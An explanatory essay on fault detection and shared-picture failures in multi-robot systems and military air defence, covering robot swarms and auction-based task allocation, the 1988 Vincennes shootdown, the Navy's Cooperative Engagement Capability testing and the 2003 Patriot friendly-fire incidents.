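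A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, predicts each new progress reading. The detector then computes d = e²/S, where e is the prediction error and S is the variance the filter predicts for that error. For a healthy robot, d averages about 1. A designer who accepts false triggers on 5% of healthy readings would set the threshold for d at 3.84.

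The detector also triggers when a robot's progress stays close to zero for a set number of readings, even if d looks normal. It declares no new faults while the filter's uncertainty is too large. A robot's label changes only after several triggers in a row, first from healthy to suspect and then, if the triggers continue, to fault. The assignment program gives a suspect robot a moderate penalty and a faulty one a very large penalty.

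Cline and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four robots, three tasks and ten readings a second. When extra noise disturbed one robot's progress readings, the detector flagged a fault after 11 readings, or 1.1 seconds. The program then moved a healthy robot to the faulty robot's task, and the idle robot took over the healthy robot's task. When another robot's progress rate was off by a constant amount, the detector flagged the fault after eight readings, and the idle robot took over the faulty robot's task directly. The healthy robots completed all three tasks in both tests. The detector flagged an immobilised robot within four readings.

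Small faults often went undetected. Detection accuracy was 47% when noise was 34% above normal and 93% when it was 46% above normal. For a constant error in the progress rate, accuracy rose from 26% at an error of 0.028 to 96% at 0.040. The paper lists comparisons with simpler detectors and with versions without the penalty for changes, but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

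Requiring K triggers in a row before changing a robot's label reduces false alarms but delays detection by at least K − 1 readings. If a healthy reading triggers by chance with probability α, and the errors are independent, the probability of K triggers in a row is about α^K. Four robots with ten readings a second and an α of 5% would produce two false triggers a second. Requiring three in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 200 seconds, with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the detector uses a window of 15 readings and successive windows overlap almost entirely, so their errors are correlated. A robot that pauses on purpose can also look stalled.

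A monitor like this would not have caught Drone 4's faulty gauge before the auction, because the drone makes normal progress until its battery runs out and it stalls. If the landing also breaks the radio, the progress reports stop, the filter's uncertainty grows, and the detector declares no new faults. Designers would need a separate time limit for drones that stop reporting.

### Bidding on a robot's behalf

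An operator who suspects the gauge could retask Drone 3 by hand, but plain CBBA offers no way to do this within the auction. Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025) add one in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*. In their version, I-CBBA, one agent can bid on behalf of another, which they call intercession. Every bid carries a priority level, for example 0 for the robots and 1 for the operator. When two bids exist for the same robot and the same task, the one with the higher priority replaces the other, even if it is smaller. The auction then runs as usual.

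In one example, three robots compete to carry medical supplies to earthquake survivors. A ground robot bids 10 and two drones bid 8 and 6. The operator knows that the building is unstable and has seen a fallen power line on the ground robot's route, which the robots' sensors missed. The operator can give the job to the lower-bidding drone by bidding 11 on its behalf. A milder option is to multiply both drones' bids by ten, to 80 and 60, which keeps the job from the ground robot but still leaves the choice of drone to the auction.

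On the hillside, the operator could replace Drone 4's bid of 10 with a 2, and Drone 3 would win the far strip with its 7. The operator would also have to correct Drone 4's bids for any other tasks, since the same gauge inflates them all. The correction gives every drone back its assignment in the left-hand column of the table. This wastes no flying time if the drones haven't set off, but if they are halfway to the wrong areas, all of them have to turn round.

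Guillet and colleagues ran 880 simulations with four robots and 50 tasks on a grid. A robot that reached a location might find a second job there. Each second job required one of two skills, and each robot had only one. The operator was a program that foresaw some of these jobs and bid on behalf of suitable robots, intervening in anything from none to all of the tasks. Full intervention cut the delay in the second jobs by at least two-thirds for every mix of tasks. Total delay, which includes the time taken to reach the locations, also fell in most mixes, by up to 30%.

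In the most uneven mix, 39 of the 40 second jobs required the same skill. The operator's bids sent nearly all the work to the robots with that skill, leaving the others underused, and total delay was 17% lower with plain CBBA. Even correct information about individual tasks can therefore slow the whole team. Intervention also increased the number of messages.

The simulated operator never acted on a false report, so the results show the value of good information rather than how well people would use the method. The priority rule makes an operator's mistake hard to undo. Suppose the operator trusts the full reading on the screen and bids 11 for Drone 4 to make sure it wins the far strip. If the gauge then recovers, Drone 4's own bid falls to 2, but the operator's 11 has priority and stays in force. Without the override, the auction would have corrected itself. If the operator loses contact,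 the last bid remains active because the robots lack the priority to replace it. Guillet and colleagues suggest refining the method with conditional rules, and a simple rule would be to set an expiry time on the operator's bids.

They also argue that I-CBBA keeps CBBA's guarantee of agreement, since it changes only the scores. That is reasonable if bids don't change while the robots reach agreement. An operator who revises bids every few minutes could keep the drones turning back and forth, as the loose gauge did.

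### Dead motors, live signals

Drone 4 causes trouble because its radio and bidding software still work. If it had broken down completely before the auction, it would have placed no bids, and Drone 3 would have won the far strip at once.

The same pattern appears in robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that follow local rules without dividing up tasks in advance. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) studied a swarm that travels to a beacon and surrounds it. To stay together, each robot regularly broadcasts its presence by radio and turns back when it is losing touch with its neighbours.

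Winfield and Nembrini judged the effect of six kinds of fault on each of five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects. All six serious cases involved a robot that couldn't travel but still took part in the network. Its neighbours go on treating it as a member and stay near it, so it acts as an anchor. A robot with no power drops out of the network, and the others drive round it. Winfield and Nembrini rated this total breakdown as the least serious fault for the swarm.

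They put this into a simple reliability formula:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here N is the number of robots, p₁ is the probability that a given robot loses only its motors, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. The first term is the chance that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. Beyond that, each extra robot increases the risk of an anchor more than it reduces the risk of total failure, and at 100 robots reliability has dropped to about 0.90. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that a single anchor always stops the whole swarm, while Winfield and Nembrini found in simulations that a swarm could sometimes pull free.

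Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured how long a group of robots takes to pull free of a robot whose motors have failed. They used ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots, which moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. These robots find one another by flashing infrared light, and a robot that has not had to dodge a neighbour for 2.5 seconds turns towards the centre of the group. A robot with dead motors still flashes, so it keeps drawing the others back.

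| Failure | Mean time for the swarm to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failure caused no slowing | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute compared with the baseline, and one with dead motors delayed it by more than nine minutes, though times varied a good deal across the ten runs of each kind. With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, and up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

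Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. They treated the swarm as a system that works as long as at least k of its N robots do. If robots fail independently, at an average rate of λ each, the probability of this at time t is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) (e^(−λt))ⁱ (1 − e^(−λt))ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. From the trials they set k at 90% of N. For t they used the time the swarm needs to escape from a failed robot, because further failures during that time add to the load. A larger swarm is wider and also moves more slowly, so this time grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot.

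If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a swarm of 20 has a reliability of about 0.9, and a swarm of 40 has only 0.5. At around 34 robots, the share expected to fail during a single escape passes the 10% that the swarm can tolerate. If each robot lasts 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 still has a reliability of about 0.9. These figures are extrapolated from trials with ten robots, on the assumption that every failure is of the worst kind, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The trend is more certain, because bigger swarms have failures more often and take longer to recover from them.

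The result applies to robots that need one another to move. Drones that search separate strips depend less on their neighbours' motion, although a shared auction still links them. For the e-pucks, the results suggest that an operator override that cut all power to a robot with failed motors would turn the worst kind of failure into one of the mildest.

### Blocked tunnels and slow robots

Cutting the power to a faulty robot would not help in a narrow space, because the others couldn't easily get around it. *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025) describes an experiment in which three robots carried pellets out of a tunnel while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. The tunnel was 48 cm wide and each robot was 32 cm long. The robots had no radio contact and sensed one another mainly by touch.

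Under the ordinary rules, a robot that bumped into another either manoeuvred round it or gave up and went home. More and more of the robots gave up. In one recorded trial, they accidentally pushed the dead robot deeper into the tunnel, which worsened the blockage near the digging site.

With the new method, each robot recorded where in the tunnel it had touched other robots. Repeated contact at one spot was a sign that a robot there wasn't moving. On the way in, a robot tried to get round the obstacle or turned back, but on the way out it pushed, so the dead robot tended to move towards the exit. If pushing didn't work within a set time, the robot gave up. After 30 minutes, the teams using this method had collected nearly twice as many pellets. Each method had only three trials, and in one trial of the new method the dead robot did not end up in a clearly better position. The method also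 fails when the broken robot is at a dead end, because there is nowhere to push it.

Robots that slow down are harder to identify than robots that stop. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), a fifth of a 40-robot swarm moved at 30% of normal speed. When the healthy robots used a speed threshold to identify slow neighbours by sight and avoid them, the swarm lined up in a common direction faster and more completely. The experimenters tuned the threshold by trial for this slowdown, and a threshold set too high would lead robots to avoid healthy neighbours that had slowed for an obstacle.

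*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues for dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost every case it tested, this predictive maintenance did as well as or better than waiting for a fault to show. An early check on Drone 4 could simply compare the battery gauge with the time in the air. A gauge that still reads full after twenty minutes of flight is almost certainly wrong, and the software can detect the error before the drone bids for any work.

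## The US Navy's shared air picture, from the Vincennes to cooperative engagement

A shared picture can mislead people even when every sensor feeding it works. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar and computers had tracked the airliner accurately since take-off, but the crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

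Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had recordings from Aegis, the system that connects the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting the code the control tower had given it. The crew misreported to the captain both the type of aircraft and whether it was climbing. A mix-up over track numbers may explain part of the error about the climb.

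### One aircraft, two numbers

Warships in 1988 exchanged tracks over a radio network called Link 11. Each track had a four-digit number, so that crews on different ships could refer to the same aircraft. Each ship had its own block of numbers, which was meant to keep two ships from choosing the same one. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) gives the Vincennes's block as 4400 to 4576. The thesis draws on interviews with the ship's captain, Will Rogers.

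When two ships detect the same aircraft, it starts with two track numbers. The Vincennes's computer compared incoming tracks with its own. When two matched, it automatically treated them as one aircraft, kept one number and released the other. It did not alert the operators that a number had changed.

Flight 655's track number changed within about a minute of take-off, from 4474, which the Vincennes had assigned, to 4131, which the frigate USS Sides reported.

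| Time (UTC) | Track 4474 | Track 4131 |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655, as the Vincennes reports it | Not yet in use |
| 06:48 | The Vincennes tells the other ships to drop it | Flight 655 |
| 06:51 | A friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, as HMS Manchester reports it | Flight 655 |
| 06:52 | An operator on the Vincennes calls it up for five seconds | Flight 655 |
| 40 seconds later | The track leaves the Vincennes's system | Flight 655 |

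Rogers told Dotterway that the strike aircraft was an A-6, a US Navy jet. Another American ship, the USS Spruance, had given the jet the number 4474 outside the Vincennes's network. The number entered the network when the British ship HMS Manchester joined.

### What the reused number can explain

In Rogers's account, the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away when he asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. The computer correctly displayed the A-6, which now had that number and was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

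The recordings support part of this. The operator who called up 4474 at 06:52 would have seen an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, 110 nautical miles away. Two crew members later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the supposed F-14. Those figures fit the A-6 better than the airliner, whose recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit. Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes crew members remembered. Most of the earlier ones were close to the recordings, but many of the later ones were thousands of feet too low. Dotterway concludes that the crew were reading data from two aircraft.

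The timing fits this explanation less well. Track 4474 left the system no later than about 06:53:45. The investigators found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about then, and that the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting a descent shortly afterwards. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The A-6 would also have had to lose about 4,000 feet in 40 seconds to account for the 7,800 feet that several people remembered. However, two operators recalled a descent starting earlier, at 20 miles or more, when 4474 could still have been on the system. The reused number may have started the belief in a descent, but it doesn't easily explain the last reports before the missiles were launched.

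The investigators had other possible explanations, including that the coordinator misread his display or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack he expected. The Department of Defense report rules out a "track crossover", but only in the sense of two aircraft sharing the number 4131. It does not rule out that someone asked for 4474 and got the wrong aircraft.

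*The Vicennes incident*, a later Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the track-number mix-up as one possible explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, presents it as fact and adds that the computer reassigned the number, whereas the investigation's timeline has HMS Manchester sending it. Rogers called the track numbers just one piece of the puzzle.

### Why the crew expected an attack

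The F-14 identification came from a separate error. Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But one operator on the Vincennes saw an answer in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

This operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport the military also used. His equipment accepted answers only from a chosen area, which did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the Mode II answer, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the ship. The operator announced a possible F-14 to the crew, and another operator added an F-14 label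 to the track on the large screens. The Aegis computer never linked a Mode II answer to the airliner.

Several checks then failed. A crew member looked for the flight in the timetable but didn't find it, partly because it had left 27 minutes late, as Cox notes. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

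Rogers also relied on spoken reports, because the large screens couldn't show altitude. His air-defence adviser passed on reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's data.

Two people outside the Vincennes could have intervened. The task force commander could have vetoed the attack, but he had no usable real-time data link and knew only what its crew told him. He agreed to the attack on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had the airliner, track 4131, on his own radar and judged that it was no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, he reasoned that it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson assumed the Vincennes had a better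 picture and therefore didn't send his assessment, so the network carried the Sides's track to the Vincennes without it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the error was unlikely to have settled the decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Both considered Rogers's decision reasonable given the information he had.

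The investigation recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, make the transponder equipment follow the selected aircraft, and train crews to deal with civilian traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. None of the investigation's recommendations for the Aegis equipment concerned track numbers. Even an alert when a number changed, or a delay before anyone could reuse it, would have made the events Rogers described much less likely.

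### Sharing measurements instead of tracks

The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares data at an earlier stage than Link 11. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes two main parts in *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*. A data distribution system sends radar and transponder measurements between equipped ships and aircraft within line of sight of each other. A processor on each ship or aircraft combines the measurements it receives with local ones to form tracks. The ship's combat system displays these tracks and can use them to aim weapons.

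Suppose two ships each detect an incoming missile. With Link 11, each ship would work out its own track, and their computers would then have to match the two tracks to the same missile. With CEC, both ships' processors use the measurements from both radars, and should produce the same track if they have the same data and process it in the same way. A ship can also use another ship's measurements when its own view is poor. Exchanging raw measurements also avoids double counting.

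The processors still have to match each measurement to an aircraft, so the matching problem remains, but at a different stage. Each ship also has to feed the result into a combat system that other engineers may have built years earlier.

### Two cruisers held back from deployment

Connecting CEC to the ships' own systems caused trouble on the first two cruisers to install it, the USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg. Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998) quotes Richard Price, a naval analyst at the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but Price said they did not work together properly and had limited ability to launch weapons. CEC had to join old and new systems from different vendors, each with its own programs and databases.

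The Navy kept both cruisers from deploying with a battle group, and admirals met and ordered a fix. Officials postponed CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal 1998 to fiscal 2000 to give developers time to find and solve the problems, and they delayed the decision on full-rate production. The audit office recommended cutting $47.3 million for CEC from the next defence budget.

Testing each system separately could not have shown whether they would work together. The number of connections also grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems that all exchange data form 45 pairs, and a software update to one system requires rechecking nine of them. Route Fifty reports a similar problem with a weapons system in another battle group, but engineers fixed the problem in time for the ships to deploy.

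The Navy can look for such faults on land. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, describes a test network called DEP that connects real combat systems at different sites. Each system receives simulated radar signals from the same scripted scenario, and the systems exchange data as if their ships were at sea together. Testers can then see whether the group keeps a common air picture. Operators have little to do in these tests, which helps to isolate faults in the machines but means the tests would probably miss an operator asking for an aircraft by its old number.

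### What later tests found

The Navy tested the shipboard version of CEC in fiscal 2001. In a report the following year, DOT&E judged it operationally effective and suitable, meaning roughly that it works in realistic conditions and that crews can keep it running. DOT&E also reported problems with integration and interoperability, and a year later it still listed the integration of whole battle groups as needing further testing.

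Tests of the aircraft version in late fiscal 2004 showed that some deficiencies from the 2001 shipboard tests were still present, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* entry for fiscal 2005. By the time of that entry, engineers had corrected or reduced most of the deficiencies from the 2004 tests, but the Navy had not yet demonstrated this in a further test.

Matching data to the right aircraft remained difficult. In fiscal 2008 DOT&E still rated the shipboard version effective and suitable, but expected errors in tracking and engaging targets to continue until the Navy had a better track correlation system. It also found that operators were not proficient enough with CEC for a complete test of how a strike group's systems worked together.

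Eight years later, testers found that some messages did not reach every unit under certain conditions, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* entry for fiscal 2016. The units then had inconsistent pictures, which could affect how accurately they aimed their weapons. An older Aegis ship also had integration problems when it supported another ship in a December 2015 test. The fiscal 2017 entry, which has the same title, gives a better preliminary result. CEC remained effective and suitable with a newer version of Aegis and performed about as well as earlier variants.

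These verdicts are compatible, because a system can be useful overall and still fail in particular combinations of ships and software. So a crew can't take a good overall rating as proof that every ship in the group is tracking the same aircraft in the same place.

Recent tests have left CEC unproven on several types of ships and aircraft. In December 2023 the Navy tested it on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, but another unit couldn't take part because its equipment failed, so the testers couldn't evaluate how well CEC distributed data, one of their main aims. DOT&E said in its fiscal 2024 report that it had too little data to judge the current variants for Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class aircraft carriers or Aegis ships. The version on the E-2D radar aircraft also needed more testing. DOT&E had called the 2019 test of that version inadequate because the Navy did not follow the approved plan,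 and in fiscal 2024 the Navy took no action on the recommendation to test it.

DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report *Aegis Modernization Program* covers a test of updated Aegis software on the cruiser USS Chosin. It reports continuing concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the radar and the Aegis Display System. The system's displays are the captain's main view of the air picture. If they fail during an engagement, the captain has to rely on spoken reports, as Rogers did.

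## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

The Navy's ships shared data, which sometimes conflicted, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq some US Army Patriot missile batteries had little outside data to compare with their own. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Both times the Patriot crews believed they were firing at an enemy missile.

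### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the radar picture. A computer calculates the speed, height and path of each object and displays a symbol for its presumed type. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre.

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes that Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The Army originally advised against using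 automatic mode, but crews turned to it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and its apparent success led the Army to trust it.

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, so a friendly jet was in most danger when the software mistook it for a missile.

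### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of two jets returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an encrypted radio query, known as Mode 4, but the jet's transponder didn't respond. The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

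The British inquiry considered Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles far too broad. They covered the many kinds found around the world, when they could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq.

The inquiry concluded that a separate fault, most likely a loss of power, had stopped the jet's identification transponder from responding. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches in flight, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had procedures for returning without a working transponder but didn't know they needed them.

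The software also used the lack of an answer as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. If the crew took the silence as confirmation of the symbol, they were counting the same evidence twice.

Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of identification, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry judged that this made the accident more likely. Loading them would have made no difference, though, if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

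Other units had a wider view of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that the battery depended on Mode 4 alone for identification. The battery had no data link through which another unit, such as a radar aircraft, could have corrected the mistake.

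According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counted from a later moment. The soldiers were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and had engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, according to FlightGlobal (2004). They fired when the Tornado was 25 km away. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

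A human decision therefore preceded this launch, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules. Central Command found no negligence.

The British inquiry found that the airmen had followed the published speeds and heights for the return and had not switched off their identification equipment. Some early accounts had blamed them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* mentions reports that the jet had missed its assigned return zone.

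Three days after the Tornado's loss, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive reports that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

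On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. One battery reported a missile to the battalion command centre, which marked one jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the soldiers at all three sites more confident in the other reports.

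*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes the second crew's display. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had accompanied the battalion earlier in the war, relied on Army sources for this part. The screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. Another page of data would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

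The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Riggs's sources also describe an order to prepare the launchers, followed by the automatic launch of two missiles. The Post's version, in which the command centre ordered the launch, probably describes the order's effect rather than the director's intent.

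The standby setting blocked the launchers but did not cancel the automatic decision to fire, so the order that lifted the block also released the shot. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire with an operator.

The accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The interceptor, a PAC-3, carries its own radar seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. When it reached the place where the missile should have been, the seeker found the F/A-18. According to Central Command's summary, the batteries detected the jet itself and mistook it for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the summary doesn't explain why.

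Hawley's version is more credible because his team had read the investigation boards' documents, but the two versions may be partly compatible. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that batteries placed close together picked up one another's radar signals. Their computers might then have produced false targets and matched them to real aircraft nearby. Investigators could not replay the events because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

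Patriots had fired at phantom targets in the Gulf War, and in 1992 an Army official acknowledged that electronic noise from other American equipment had contributed, according to GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Before the 2003 invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare to engage a missile on their screens until a contractor ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks. Douglas (2003) reports in the Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about such anomalies.

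The lead F/A-18 escaped. Its symbol also changed to a ballistic missile on the screens of another battery, about 100 miles further south. That crew had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, the same battery's screens showed fifteen missiles at once while it was out of contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the display and held back.

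The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the soldiers knew they had hit an aircraft. Central Command took no disciplinary action, although its investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News.

### Missing links and shared mistakes

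One of the three shortfalls the Defense Science Board identified was that the Mode 4 identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive, the equipment performed poorly partly because so many units were sending queries that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders.

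The second shortfall was in the links between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS, the Air Force's radar aircraft. The panel found that these systems lacked the communication links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information, although people tended to assume that they routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact, and even that connection was sometimes weak.

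Under this assumption, air planners could send a jet home past a Patriot battery believing that its crew would know about the flight, while the crew could take the lack of a warning from higher command to mean that no friendly aircraft was there. The battery that shot down the Tornado would have looked like part of a network on a map of the defences. The British inquiry found that those who planned the return procedures had not taken account of the Patriots' positions and likely fields of fire.

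The F/A-18 case shows that connecting batteries is not enough to prevent a friendly shootdown. The batteries and the command centre exchanged reports, but the reports came from the same kind of radar and software. If interference between the radars produced the false track, the reports' agreement had a common cause and was little evidence that the track was real. Like the battery in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado, these batteries needed information from outside the Patriot force.

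The third shortfall was how crews operated the system. The protocol was largely automatic, and the operators had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board rounds this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. When enemy missiles are this rare, even a very accurate system can produce many false alarms relative to real ones.

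Suppose the software mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, it would raise about four false alarms. If all nine real missiles also trigger alarms, about three alarms in ten would be false.

| Friendly sorties marked as missiles | Expected false alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of missile alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
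| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Even in the last row, there is about a one-in-three chance that the software marks at least one friendly aircraft as a missile.

These rates are hypothetical. The two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,500 sorties, but Patriot misclassified aircraft more often than that, since crews held their fire in other cases. Riggs also reports hundreds of false tracks where there was no aircraft, which further lower the odds that a missile track is real. With 200 such tracks and nine real missiles, only about one missile track in 23 would be real.

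A single flight could also pass many radars. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, and the Defense Science Board estimates that this made millions of observations of friendly aircraft possible. With that many observations, even a one-in-a-million chance of error in each could endanger someone.

A second battery's report helps only if its errors are independent. If two batteries independently misclassify one sortie in 10,000, the chance that both misclassify the same one is one in 100 million, or 0.0004 expected cases in the whole war. If interference always misleads both together, the expected number stays at about four. Soldiers who see two matching reports can't tell whether the batteries' errors are independent.

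Crews could trust the same software much more in a large missile attack. With 200 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives 0.1 expected false alarms, compared with 200 real ones. Crews trained for that kind of war had good reason to fire quickly, but in Iraq an alarm was much more likely to be false.

### Test results that did not reach the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain why Patriot had fired on friendly aircraft. Hawley's team read the investigations, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, had been against friendly aircraft, a figure that alarmed Vane and that opens Hawley's 2007 report.

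Hawley traces this to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough thought for the effect on human performance. Operators get whatever work the machine can't do. Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to what that work was, whether people could do it and how to train them for it.

Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and other objects. Developers didn't fully fix the problem in later software, and the Army didn't cover it in its training or operating procedures. Crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Their training relied on routine drills, and the Army often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers.

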